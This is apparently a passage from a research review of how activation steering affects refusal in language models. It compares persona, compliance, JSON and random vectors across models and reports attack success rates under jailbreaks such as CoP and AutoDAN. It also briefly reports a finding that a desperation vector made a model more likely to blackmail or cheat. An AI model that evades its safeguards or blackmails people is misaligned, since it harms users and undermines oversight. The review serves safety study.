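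Steering barely changed the average rates in other models. Gemma-3-27B went from 10.7% with the unsteered neutral persona to 10.8% under steering, and Qwen3.5-27B went from 4.3% to 3.5%. The researchers suggest that safety training in these models is robust to steering. But they used the same raw strength in all four models, and the norm of the residual stream varies between models, so a vector that strongly affects Llama may have little effect on Gemma. Llama was also the only model in which they checked how strongly the personas came through, so the larger models may have stayed safe because they never took on the personas.

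Qwen3.5-9B also had a low average, at 9.4%, but some vectors scored much higher. A "competitive achiever" persona reached 44.5%, and the conscientious and agreeable persona reached 23.5%. The conscientious and agreeable persona had the highest rate of any persona in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It reached 60.0% at a higher steering strength, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona.

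### Persona vectors and refusal

Researchers make difference-in-means vectors, usually called persona vectors, by telling a model to act out a trait and then its opposite. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, made one for a "compliant" persona and tested it on 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.4% to 1.6%.

Steering Llama toward a compliant persona raised real compliance from 1.0% to 42.2% of answers. Another 56.2% of the steered answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so a study that counted only refusals would make the loss of safety look more than twice as large. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9% and real compliance rose from 5.1% to 30.0%. These increases in compliance are large, but they are less surprising than the conscientiousness result because a compliant persona is close to the opposite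 of refusing.

The effect of a vector can also depend on the persona the model is already playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model along a direction linked to its preferences. At one steering strength, the model complied with 45% of the most harmful requests as the default assistant and 95% when a prompt gave it an evil persona. Without steering, the model refused to play the evil persona and complied with none of these requests. So a vector that a developer has tested only with the default persona may be more dangerous once a user sets up a role-play.

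The safety evidence is less direct for the best-known persona vectors, such as sycophancy and hallucination. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, the model should not need to learn it from the training data. The finished model runs without a vector, so this isn't activation steering in the usual sense. The researchers also steered models at inference, but in those tests they measured only the trait and the coherence of the answers.

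With the hallucination vector, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The starting rates were high because fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had apparently damaged refusal, and the vector may have prevented some of that damage.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and all three models improved on at least one safety benchmark while getting worse on another. In Llama, for example, the ASR on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. These mixed results are a reason for caution about small changes in the other studies too, particularly the audit by Li and colleagues, which measured safety on a single benchmark.

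### Steering away from the Assistant

Chat models have a default character, the helpful and harmless assistant that developers train them to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks how fully a model is in this character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a lawyer and a jester. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant.

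They tested this direction with jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering away from the Assistant raised the success rate slightly, and steering towards it lowered the rate significantly. The drop came mostly from models engaging with the question but redirecting to a harmless answer, rather than from extra refusals.

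The small rise is hard to interpret because the jailbreaks already worked so well that there was little room for an increase. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the same questions, but the steering test didn't include the questions in this plain form. It is therefore unclear whether a vector for a character trait such as theatricality would weaken refusal of plain requests by moving the model away from the Assistant.

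Lu and colleagues also used the axis to make models safer. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they set a minimum for how far the activation must point towards the Assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's component along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 3, the formula leaves a component of 5 unchanged and raises a component of 1 to 3 by adding 2v. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical value and applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, relative to the starting rate, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

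### Emotion and sentiment

There is very little evidence on whether steering a model's emotions weakens refusal. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Emotion Concepts in LLMs*, a summary from the education site DAIR.AI Academy, strengthening the vector for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task. These are serious safety failures in how a model pursues a goal, but a model could become more prone to them and still refuse to write malware.

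*EmoRSS* (2026) measures refusal, but it puts the emotion in the user's prompt instead of steering the model. Emotional wording made two models more likely to refuse harmless requests and had no consistent effect on how often they refused harmful ones. This is weak evidence about steering, because Llama's response to a persona in a prompt poorly predicted its response to the matching vector.

There seems to be no published test of whether steering a model toward positive or negative sentiment changes how often it refuses. This is surprising because adjusting sentiment is a common use of steering and the test would be easy to run. The results for other traits give no basis for assuming that a vector for positive sentiment is safe.

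### Vectors built on harmful behavior

Vectors derived from harmful examples, like those of Cao and colleagues, are a separate problem because they can push a model towards harmful behavior in general. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) optimized vectors to make a model write a single piece of malicious code, and the steered model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. These vectors often made the model refuse when used alone, so Dunefsky had to add a second vector to suppress refusal. The second vector caused far less misalignment by itself.

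## Vectors meant to make a model more useful

Developers often steer a model for practical reasons, such as making it refuse fewer harmless requests or produce JSON that another program can read. Xiong and colleagues tested vectors for these two purposes on three open models. The vectors worked, but the models also answered many more harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that more careful steering can leave refusal of plain harmful requests mostly intact and still make a model much easier to jailbreak.

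### Who controls the vector

In much of the earlier work on steering and safety, the person who steers the model is also the attacker. A harmful steering vector adds little to what that person can already do, because steering requires access to the model's internals, and somebody who has the weights can also break refusal by, for example, removing the refusal direction or fine-tuning on harmful examples.

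In Xiong and colleagues' threat model, a developer chooses a steering vector, fixes it and offers the steered model as a service. A separate attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. The attacker can't see the activations or change the vector, but can keep rewriting a request until the model answers it.

This is more worrying in one respect, because the developer weakens the model's safety while trying to improve the product, and every attacker benefits without needing special access or even knowing that the developer has steered the model. But the tests cover only the model. A real service might also filter prompts and answers, which could stop some harmful answers from reaching anyone.

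### How the compliance and JSON vectors work

The researchers built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, such as a request to punctuate a sentence, and used no harmful requests. They paired each instruction with the start of a helpful answer and with the start of a refusal, and recorded the model's activations on both. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Since the two versions of each example differ only in the response, this direction should mostly separate complying from refusing. The analysis doesn't determine which end of the direction represents compliance, so the researchers oriented the vector towards compliance themselves.

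They added this vector at nine layers (15 and 17 to 24) with a strength of 1.3 in every model. They chose the strength by trying several values on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, looking for one that gave good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful questions from the SorryBench benchmark. This means they selected it partly for the effect they later reported as a side effect. A developer who wanted to keep the model safe would have preferred a strength at which it still refused the harmful questions, and might have seen a smaller drop in refusals.

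The JSON vector is a difference-in-means vector from 400 pairs of queries, such as "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and scaled the result to length one, giving a vector u. The strength is not fixed but depends on the current activation:

h′ = h + cu, where c = z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩

Here ⟨h, u⟩ is the activation's component along u, and z̄ is the average of that component over prompts that ask for JSON. If z̄ is 6 and the current component is 2, the formula adds 4u. If the current component is 7, it subtracts u. Either way, the component ends up at 6, about where a typical request for JSON would put it.

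The researchers applied the JSON vector only at layer 6 in Llama-3-8B, layer 15 in Gemma-7B and layer 16 in Llama-2-7B. They picked the layer that gave the most valid JSON in each model and didn't consider safety, so the selection problem with the compliance vector doesn't arise here.

### Gains on harmless tasks

The researchers measured the benefits of each vector on 100 prompts that they had not used to build it:

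| Model | Refusals of harmless requests, without and with the compliance vector | Valid JSON, without and with the JSON vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

A general measure of answer quality also rose in all three models under compliance steering.

The compliance vector could barely help Llama-3-8B, which refused only two of the 100 harmless requests before steering. Gemma-7B refused 18, and steering nearly eliminated those refusals. Alpaca isn't a very demanding test of needless refusal, though, since few of its instructions sound dangerous.

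The unsteered models already produced valid JSON more than 60% of the time, so the test prompts must have included an instruction to produce it. The vector therefore makes a model follow such an instruction more reliably, and a developer would probably use the two together.

### Harmful answers to plain requests

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models all 400 HarmBench requests, first in plain form and then through CoP, an automated jailbreak that some of the same researchers had developed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each case:

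| Model | Vector | Plain request | With CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0% | 77% |
| | Compliance | 16% | 94.25% |
| | JSON | 11.5% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 2% | 71% |
| | Compliance | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| | JSON | 20% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 3.25% | 71% |
| | Compliance | 25.5% | 93.5% |
| | JSON | 15.5% | 90.25% |

On plain requests, the compliance vector raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, or 146 more harmful answers out of 400. The model also refused two fewer harmless requests out of 100, a benefit far too small to justify the additional harmful answers. Even for Gemma-7B, where the vector solved a real problem, most developers would probably reject it if they knew how many more harmful answers it caused.

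In each model, the JSON vector increased harmful answers less than the compliance vector did, with a rise about half to three quarters as large. It still made Llama-2-7B give harmful answers to 46 requests, compared with none without steering.

These rises are far too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear how dangerous the additional answers were. A quarter of the HarmBench requests are for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and the study reports only totals across all request types. The results would be less alarming if steering mainly made the models more willing to reproduce lyrics than if it made them explain how to build weapons.

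The researchers also measured refusals of harmful requests from SorryBench, using two automated judges. The judges disagreed wildly about one of the unsteered models: one put the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B at 25%, and the other put it at 86%. The second judge, a language model fine-tuned for this benchmark, found these refusal rates:

| Model | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
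| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Compliance steering lowered refusals in Llama-3-8B even more than the HarmBench results suggest. But the JSON vector lowered refusals by only 3 to 5 points, and a drop of that size in any one model could be noise. Under the first judge, the drops for the JSON vector were 2 to 15 points. The evidence that JSON steering seriously weakens refusal therefore comes mainly from HarmBench.

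*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with a CAA vector for corrigibility, which a developer might well want in a model. The ASR on 320 plain HarmBench requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. This is surprising because Li and colleagues found that trait vectors changed the same model's ASR on plain requests by only about three points on average.

The way the researchers counted may be part of the explanation. Aravindan and colleagues define the ASR as one minus the refusal rate, which could include answers that neither refuse nor help. They also report a starting rate of 32.5% for the same unsteered model in another experiment of the same size. Differences of a few points between their results may therefore not mean much, but a rise of 16 points is still hard to dismiss.

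### Automated jailbreaks

CoP already succeeded against the unsteered models 71% to 77% of the time. Steering raised these rates by 8.5 to 22.5 percentage points. These increases are smaller than some of those for plain requests, but a rate that starts at 77% can rise by at most 23 points.

The effect is clearer in the share of attacks that each model still resists. Llama-2-7B resisted 23% of attacks without steering and 5.75% with the compliance vector, a drop of three quarters. Gemma-7B's resistance fell by slightly more, and Llama-3-8B's by about a third. Llama-3-8B had the largest loss on plain requests but the smallest under attack, so a developer can't estimate one loss from the other.

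The success rates measured under attack are less precise than they look, because an automated attack adapts to the model's answers and may proceed differently on each run. In a smaller comparison in the study's appendix, CoP succeeded 93% of the time against Llama-3-8B with the compliance vector, compared with 81.25% in the main results. The study also mentions success rates of up to 99%, but the highest rate in its tables is 94.25%, which is rounded up to 95% in the text.

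Some of the other comparisons used only 50 requests. The JSON vector raised PAIR's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 10% to 14%, and TAP's from 20% to 26%. These increases fit the general pattern, but they amount to only two and three more harmful answers, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested the compliance vector, with 50 requests per model, on a version of Llama-3-8B with additional training against jailbreaks and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Without steering, neither model gave any harmful answers to plain requests. With the vector, the Llama model gave one and GPT-OSS-20B gave three. Under CoP, the vector raised the success rate from 52% to 70% for the Llama model and from 62% to 84% for GPT-OSS-20B.

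In the Llama model, a vector that caused only one harmful answer across 50 plain requests seems to have given CoP nine more successes. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS-20B, with 11 more successes, and it suggests that the problem isn't confined to the older models in the main experiment.

### Is a compliance vector just a refusal vector in reverse?

There is an obvious objection to the compliance results. Xiong and colleagues adapted a method for making models refuse, and they obtained the compliance vector by reversing the sign of the refusal vector:

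v(comply) = −v(refuse)

Arditi and colleagues had already shown that suppressing a refusal direction makes models answer harmful requests, so we should expect a model to refuse less when a developer steers it away from refusing.

The results of Aravindan and colleagues support this objection by showing the same trade-off in the opposite direction. When they added a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with harmless requests that sounded harmful also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. Like the anti-LGBTQ vector in the audit by Li and colleagues, this vector seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

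Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their vector is meant to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, and they call it a side effect that the vector also suppresses refusals of harmful ones. That distinction is fair, and the result is useful to developers who assume that a vector made entirely from harmless instructions must be harmless. But it is little evidence about whether steering is dangerous when the goal has nothing to do with refusal.

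The JSON vector is a better answer to the sign-reversal objection, which can't explain its effects. The examples used to build it contrast a formatting instruction with no instruction, and neither side contains a refusal. It also wasn't tuned on harmful prompts. It still raised the ASR on plain requests by 11.5 to 18 points and made CoP more effective against all three models.

It is still unclear how much of the damage is specific to JSON. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors also break refusal, but Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size. The damage could come from pushing the model towards structured output, which would make it less likely to begin with an ordinary refusal, or from disturbing the activations in almost any direction. Either would be a problem for the developer, but they would probably need different remedies.

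A second useful comparison would be an unsteered model with a JSON instruction in the prompt. Some of the loss might come from asking for JSON at all, in which case replacing steering with a prompt would not avoid that part.

### Measuring what steering should leave alone

The compliance vector of Xiong and colleagues was fairly crude, and a more careful developer might do better. Goyal and Daumé studied this possibility for over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they sound harmful. For example, it might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Ideally, steering would make the model answer this request without changing anything else.

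They call this property specificity and divide it into three parts:

| Kind of specificity | What steering should preserve | How they tested it for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity (how predictable the text is), MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math problems |
| Control | Behavior closely related to the target | Safety on plain harmful requests |
| Robust | The same related behavior under unusual or hostile prompts | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak in front |

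The result for each test is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score, so a negative number means steering made the model worse.

Robust specificity is easy to confuse with generalization. A vector that reduces over-refusal on new kinds of harmless prompts generalizes well, but it could still leave the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that most had checked fluency or general ability. Only two had checked closely related behavior, and none had tested whether that behavior persisted under attack.

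They compared five ways of steering:

- Difference in means is the method behind CAA and the JSON vector.
- A linear probe trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations and uses its weights as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector starts from the desired answers and adjusts the vector until the model is more likely to produce them.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the previous two methods.
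- Partial orthogonalization finds a direction for over-refusal, takes out some of its overlap with genuine refusal, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

They tested these methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters, using 256 training examples for each vector. They intervened at a single layer and token position because they expected this to disturb the model less than steering everywhere. For the methods that add a vector, they chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests that sounded harmful and compliance with harmful ones. This is much closer to what a responsible developer would do than selecting for a low refusal rate on harmful questions.

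The jailbreak test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 existing jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. Unlike CoP, these jailbreaks did not adapt to the model's answers.

### Safe on plain requests, weaker under attack

Most of the methods substantially reduced over-refusal. On a hard set of harmless requests that sound harmful, four of the five methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate from 52% without steering to between 86% and 90%. Steering mostly preserved general abilities.

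The results for safety were much less consistent. The scores below are one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, so 1 is perfectly safe. The ranges cover all five methods, in versions designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests:

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change from steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
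| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On plain requests, most of the changes were small and not statistically significant, and Gemma-2-2B became slightly safer. The largest drop in safety was 0.10, in Llama-3.1-8B with the linear probe. Under jailbreaks, every method made every model less safe.

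Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as a 35% to 55% drop in jailbreak robustness. These percentages are relative to the unsteered score of 0.55. The score fell by 0.19 to 0.30, or 19 to 30 percentage points, so the steered model still scored at least 0.25.

The smallest loss in safety, 0.05 in Qwen2.5-7B, came from a supervised steering vector that also reduced the model's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33 and made its writing far less fluent, so developers would be unlikely to use it.

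The test on plain requests may also make steering look safer than it would be on new ones. Goyal and Daumé used JailbreakBench for both training and testing, and it has only 100 harmful requests, so some of them may appear in both.

Even so, Xiong and colleagues found quite a different pattern, in which the compliance vector raised harmful answers to plain requests by 16 to 36.5 points. The most likely reason is that Goyal and Daumé steered at one place instead of nine layers and chose the strength to protect refusal. But they also used different requests, a different judge and mostly different models, so it is hard to say how much each choice contributed.

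The two studies agree about jailbreaks. Careful tuning seems to protect the behavior the developer tunes for, which is refusal of plain requests, but to protect much less against an attacker who words the request differently. Fixed jailbreak prompts that already circulate online also work better against the steered model, so attackers can benefit without adapting to it.

### Adding harmful examples to the training data

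If steering weakens refusal, a natural remedy is to include refusals of harmful requests in the examples that define the vector. Goyal and Daumé call this explicit control. Their basic version uses helpful answers to harmless requests, some of which sound harmful, as positive examples and needless refusals as negative examples. For explicit control, they added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples so that the vector would represent both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

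Including the harmful examples helped very little. For difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1, the average loss of safety under jailbreaks across the four models was about 17 points with or without the examples. Including them also had no clear benefit on plain requests, where these methods had done little damage.

The supervised steering vector seems to be an exception, as its average loss under jailbreaks fell from about 22 points to 12. But it also largely stopped reducing over-refusal, and a vector with less effect overall will naturally do less harm. Without the harmful examples, it had raised compliance on the hard set of harmless requests by 22 to 36 points, depending on the model. With them, the change ranged from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 16, and over-refusal got worse in Llama-3.1-8B.

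The harmful examples were all plain requests, which may be why they did not protect against jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that the model's internal representation of a harmful request with a jailbreak in front is similar to that of a harmless request, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests may also make it more likely to answer the jailbreak. A developer could add jailbreaks to the training examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not help against new attacks.

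### Projecting out genuine refusal

Partial orthogonalization, which Wang and colleagues had proposed in earlier work, is a more direct attempt to separate needless refusal from the genuine kind. It starts with a vector t for true refusal, which uses the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts as the refusal direction, and a vector f for false refusal:

f = (average h on harmless prompts that sound harmful) − (average h on ordinary harmless prompts)

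Because f and t overlap, removing f from the model's activations would also remove part of t. The method therefore subtracts some of the overlap first:

v = f − λ(t̂ · f)t̂

where t̂ is t scaled to length one and λ controls how much of the overlap to subtract. Suppose f = (3, 4) and t̂ = (0, 1). With λ = 1, v is (3, 0) and has no component left along true refusal. With λ = 0.5, it is (3, 2), so half of the overlap remains. The developer then scales v to length one and removes that direction from the activations at the chosen place. Strictly speaking, this removes a direction instead of adding a vector, but the purpose is the same.

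On plain requests, partial orthogonalization largely preserved safety, which fell by 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B and rose slightly in the other three models. It also reduced over-refusal as much as most other methods, and sometimes more. On the hard set, the compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43% to 100%.

With partial orthogonalization, safety under jailbreaks still fell by 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, and by 9 to 12 points in the others. The average loss of 14 points is somewhat smaller than the 17 points for the three methods above, and partial orthogonalization kept the benefits of steering. It is probably the best of the five methods for a developer to choose. But the loss in Llama-3.1-8B is serious, and it occurred even though the method was designed to leave genuine refusal alone.

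### Truthfulness and reasoning

Developers also steer models to make them more truthful or better at reasoning, goals that seem even further from refusal. The version of *Steering Externalities* that Xiong and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 adds vectors for both, whereas the earlier preprint covered only compliance and JSON. According to the new abstract, these vectors also weaken safety, and steering can raise attack success rates to over 80%. The abstract gives that figure for steering in general, and the preprint contained the same one, so the size of the effect for truthfulness and reasoning remains uncertain.

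*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests steering meant to reduce bias, harmful generation and hallucination, and measures its side effects on other behaviors, such as sycophancy and commonsense morality.

Goyal and Daumé studied one form of truthfulness in detail, but they did not measure refusal. Many systems ask a model to answer from a document, but the model sometimes ignores the text and relies on what it learned in training. The researchers steered models to follow the document when it contradicted what the models had learned. In one example, the model was asked who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, and the document replaced the correct answer, Arkansas, with Duke.

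As intended, steering made Llama-3.1-8B give the document's answer more often, raising the rate from 35% to between 52% and 57%. When there was no document, the model's accuracy hardly changed. But when the document was related to the question without answering it, such as a statement that Kentucky won in 1996, steering lowered accuracy from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

The other three models also did worse with irrelevant documents, and in some cases almost never gave the right answer. As with over-refusal, the steered models passed the ordinary test but failed when the prompt was misleading. This could be a poor tradeoff for a developer who wants fewer hallucinations in a search tool, because search results often include pages on the right topic that don't answer the question.

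## Which strengths, layers and models are most affected

The same vector can be harmless or dangerous depending on how strongly a developer applies it, at which layer and in which model. Most studies vary only one or two of these factors, so the evidence is incomplete.

### Stronger steering does more damage, up to a point

Korznikov and colleagues tested random directions at a range of strengths on a single request, for a bomb-making tutorial. Falcon3-7B complied most often, for 3% of directions, at a strength of 0.75 times the average activation length. At higher strengths it complied less often because its text became incoherent. Llama3.1-8B complied for 18% of directions at 2.0 times the average length, the largest strength they tried.

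Falcon's rate of harmful answers rises and then falls because a harmful answer has to be both compliant and readable. Suppose that at one steering strength a model complies 20% of the time and writes coherently 90% of the time. If the two are independent, 18% of its answers are harmful. At a higher strength it might comply 60% of the time but write coherently only 10% of the time, which gives 6%. So a low rate under very strong steering doesn't mean that the model still refuses.

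At a strength of 2.0, the added vector is twice as long as the activation. The resulting activation is about 2.2 times as long as the original and points 63 degrees away from it, so it's surprising that Llama could still write a usable tutorial.

MMLU scores barely dropped at strengths up to 0.75 for Llama and up to 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. Both of the peaks above lie outside this range, at strengths no sensible developer would use in a product. Harm inside the range matters most, because a developer who steers too hard will notice that the model performs badly and turn the strength down. If the model still does its job well and only refuses less often, the developer may release it.

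Lowering the steering strength helps but doesn't solve the problem. Korznikov and colleagues still got harmful answers with both random directions and SAE features after lowering the strengths into this range.

With trait vectors, the damage can grow much faster than the strength. Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B towards corrigibility and measured the change in attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests:

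| Multiplier | Change in ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.7 points |
| 1.0 | +16.1 points |
| 1.5 | +43.7 points |

Tripling the strength made the effect about 60 times larger, so a developer who tests a vector at 0.5 and then raises the multiplier needs to test it again.

At a multiplier of 1, this vector lowered Llama's score on MMLU by 0.8 points and on GSM8K, a set of math problems, by 6.8 points. The model was therefore still quite usable when it had already lost much of its safety. Li and Kasneci report these scores only for multipliers of 1 and −1, so it's less clear how well the model worked at 1.5.

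### Why the strengths don't compare

It is tempting to put these results on one scale and ask whether a multiplier of 1.5 is more than 0.75 activation lengths. The answer depends on two other numbers:

relative strength = multiplier × (length of v) / (average length of h)

If activations have an average length of 100 and the raw CAA vector has a length of 20, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a relative strength of 0.3. If the vector has a length of 60, the same multiplier gives a relative strength of 0.9, which is higher than the range where any of the three models above kept its MMLU score.

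The problem also arises within a single study. Li and Kasneci trained their method for repairing vectors with multipliers of ±0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but only ±0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B, because its activations were larger at the steering layer.

Other methods have no fixed strength. The JSON vector of Xiong and colleagues adds a different amount at each token, depending on the current activation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method moved the activations of Qwen3.6-27B steadily further as its coefficient rose, while two others moved them much less at the same coefficients. Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by also reporting how far steering moves the average activation.

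### Early and middle layers are more sensitive

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama3.1-8B with random directions at different layers, again using the bomb request. Steering broke refusal most often in the early and middle layers, with a peak at layer 16 of 32, and much less often in the late layers. This is plausible because a vector added near the end passes through few further layers, and the refusal may already be determined by then. However, the full sweep covers only one request, one model and one kind of vector.

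Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide some indirect support in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They steered models towards refusal to make them safer, and compared two groups of five layers, which they call recognition layers and execution layers. In the recognition layers, the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations. In the execution layers, replacing the activations on a harmful prompt with those on a harmless one has the largest effect on refusal. The recognition layers usually come earlier.

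In a version of Qwen3-8B, steering the recognition layers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 32.8% to 5.6%, while steering the execution layers cut it from 31.2% to 20.4%. At this strength, steering the recognition layers also cut the model's MMLU score from 59% to 30%, so some of the drop in jailbreaks could come from a general loss of ability. At half the strength, the MMLU score was intact, and jailbreaks succeeded 15.6% of the time with the recognition layers and 29.6% with the execution layers. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

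Developers choose a layer because steering there produces the behavior they want, and that layer is often near the middle, so steering only late layers to preserve refusal may not be practical. Li and Kasneci chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 30 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B for this reason. No study seems to have measured both the intended effect and the loss of refusal at every layer, so it is unclear whether some layers offer a better trade-off.

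The studies also steer different tokens:

| Study | Layers steered at once | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | One | Prompt and answer, except special tokens |
| Li and colleagues | One | Unclear |
| Li and Kasneci | One | All |
| Goyal and Daumé | One | One |

Li and colleagues write in one passage that they add the vector to the prompt tokens, and in another that they add it to the tokens that follow the prompt.

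Steering the special formatting tokens could affect how much refusal is lost. Korznikov and colleagues skip these tokens because doing so made the text more coherent. But Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer, so refusal may be especially vulnerable to steering there. If so, steering every token would damage refusal more than skipping the formatting tokens, even with the same vector. None of these studies compares the two directly.

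### Llama 3 models seem unusually fragile

Four studies compared an 8B model from the Llama 3 or 3.1 series with other models on plain harmful requests. The Llama model was the most affected each time. The table gives the rise in harmful answers, in percentage points:

| Study | Vector | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Random | 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B: 3.8 |
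| Xiong and colleagues | JSON | 18 | Gemma-7B: 12.3; Llama-2-7B: 11.5 |
| Li and Kasneci | Three traits, multiplier of 1 | 8.0 | Qwen2.5-14B: 1.4; Qwen2.5-7B: 0.6 |
| Zhong and Li | Compliant persona | 41.2 | Qwen2.5-7B: 24.9 |

The settings could explain some of this, since Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama more strongly than Qwen, and Xiong and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B at an earlier layer than the other two models. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for the same model to be the most affected in four different designs.

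Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the most commonly tested models in this literature. The results for SAE features, the language vectors and the most extreme Big Five results all come from it, so a developer who steers a different model may well see less damage on plain requests.

The same isn't true under jailbreaks. Averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, the three trait vectors of Li and Kasneci raised the ASR more in Qwen2.5-14B than in Llama-3.1-8B. This table shows the average change in percentage points when they added or subtracted the vectors:

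| Model | ASR without steering | −1.5 | −1 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | −11.5 | −7.6 | +10.5 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | −5.7 | −5.0 | +17.8 | +25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | +9.0 | +3.4 | +11.0 | +23.9 |

In the Qwen models, adding the vectors made the models less safe, and subtracting them mostly made the models safer. In Llama, adding or subtracting them could make the model less safe. Llama's ASR started at 1.5%, so it had little room to fall, but that doesn't explain why it rose.

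Subtracting the steering vector caused harm only under jailbreaks. At a strength of −1.5, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests fell by 0.3 points. But it rose by 19.0 points under AIM, a template that asks the model to play an amoral character, and by 23.6 points under AutoDAN, an automated attack.

Power-seeking is the most worrying case, because developers would naturally want to steer a model away from it, and doing so can make the model easier to jailbreak. Applying the power-seeking vector with a multiplier of −1 raised Llama's ASR under the refusal-suppression template by 18.4 points, while adding the vector raised it by only 4.1.

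This may be specific to Llama 3.1 rather than common to the Llama family. The Big Five study also found that steering toward either end of most traits raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B. But in the earlier audit by Li and colleagues, which included Llama-2-7B, reversing the steering vector's sign roughly reversed the effect.

### Are larger models more sensitive?

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. Their main evidence is a set of regression slopes, which measure how steeply the ASR changes with a vector's overlap with the refusal direction. A more negative slope means a stronger relationship:

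| Model | Steering layer | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 of 36 | −22 | +1 | −32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | −27 | −125 | −66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 of 48 | −20 | −181 | −154 |
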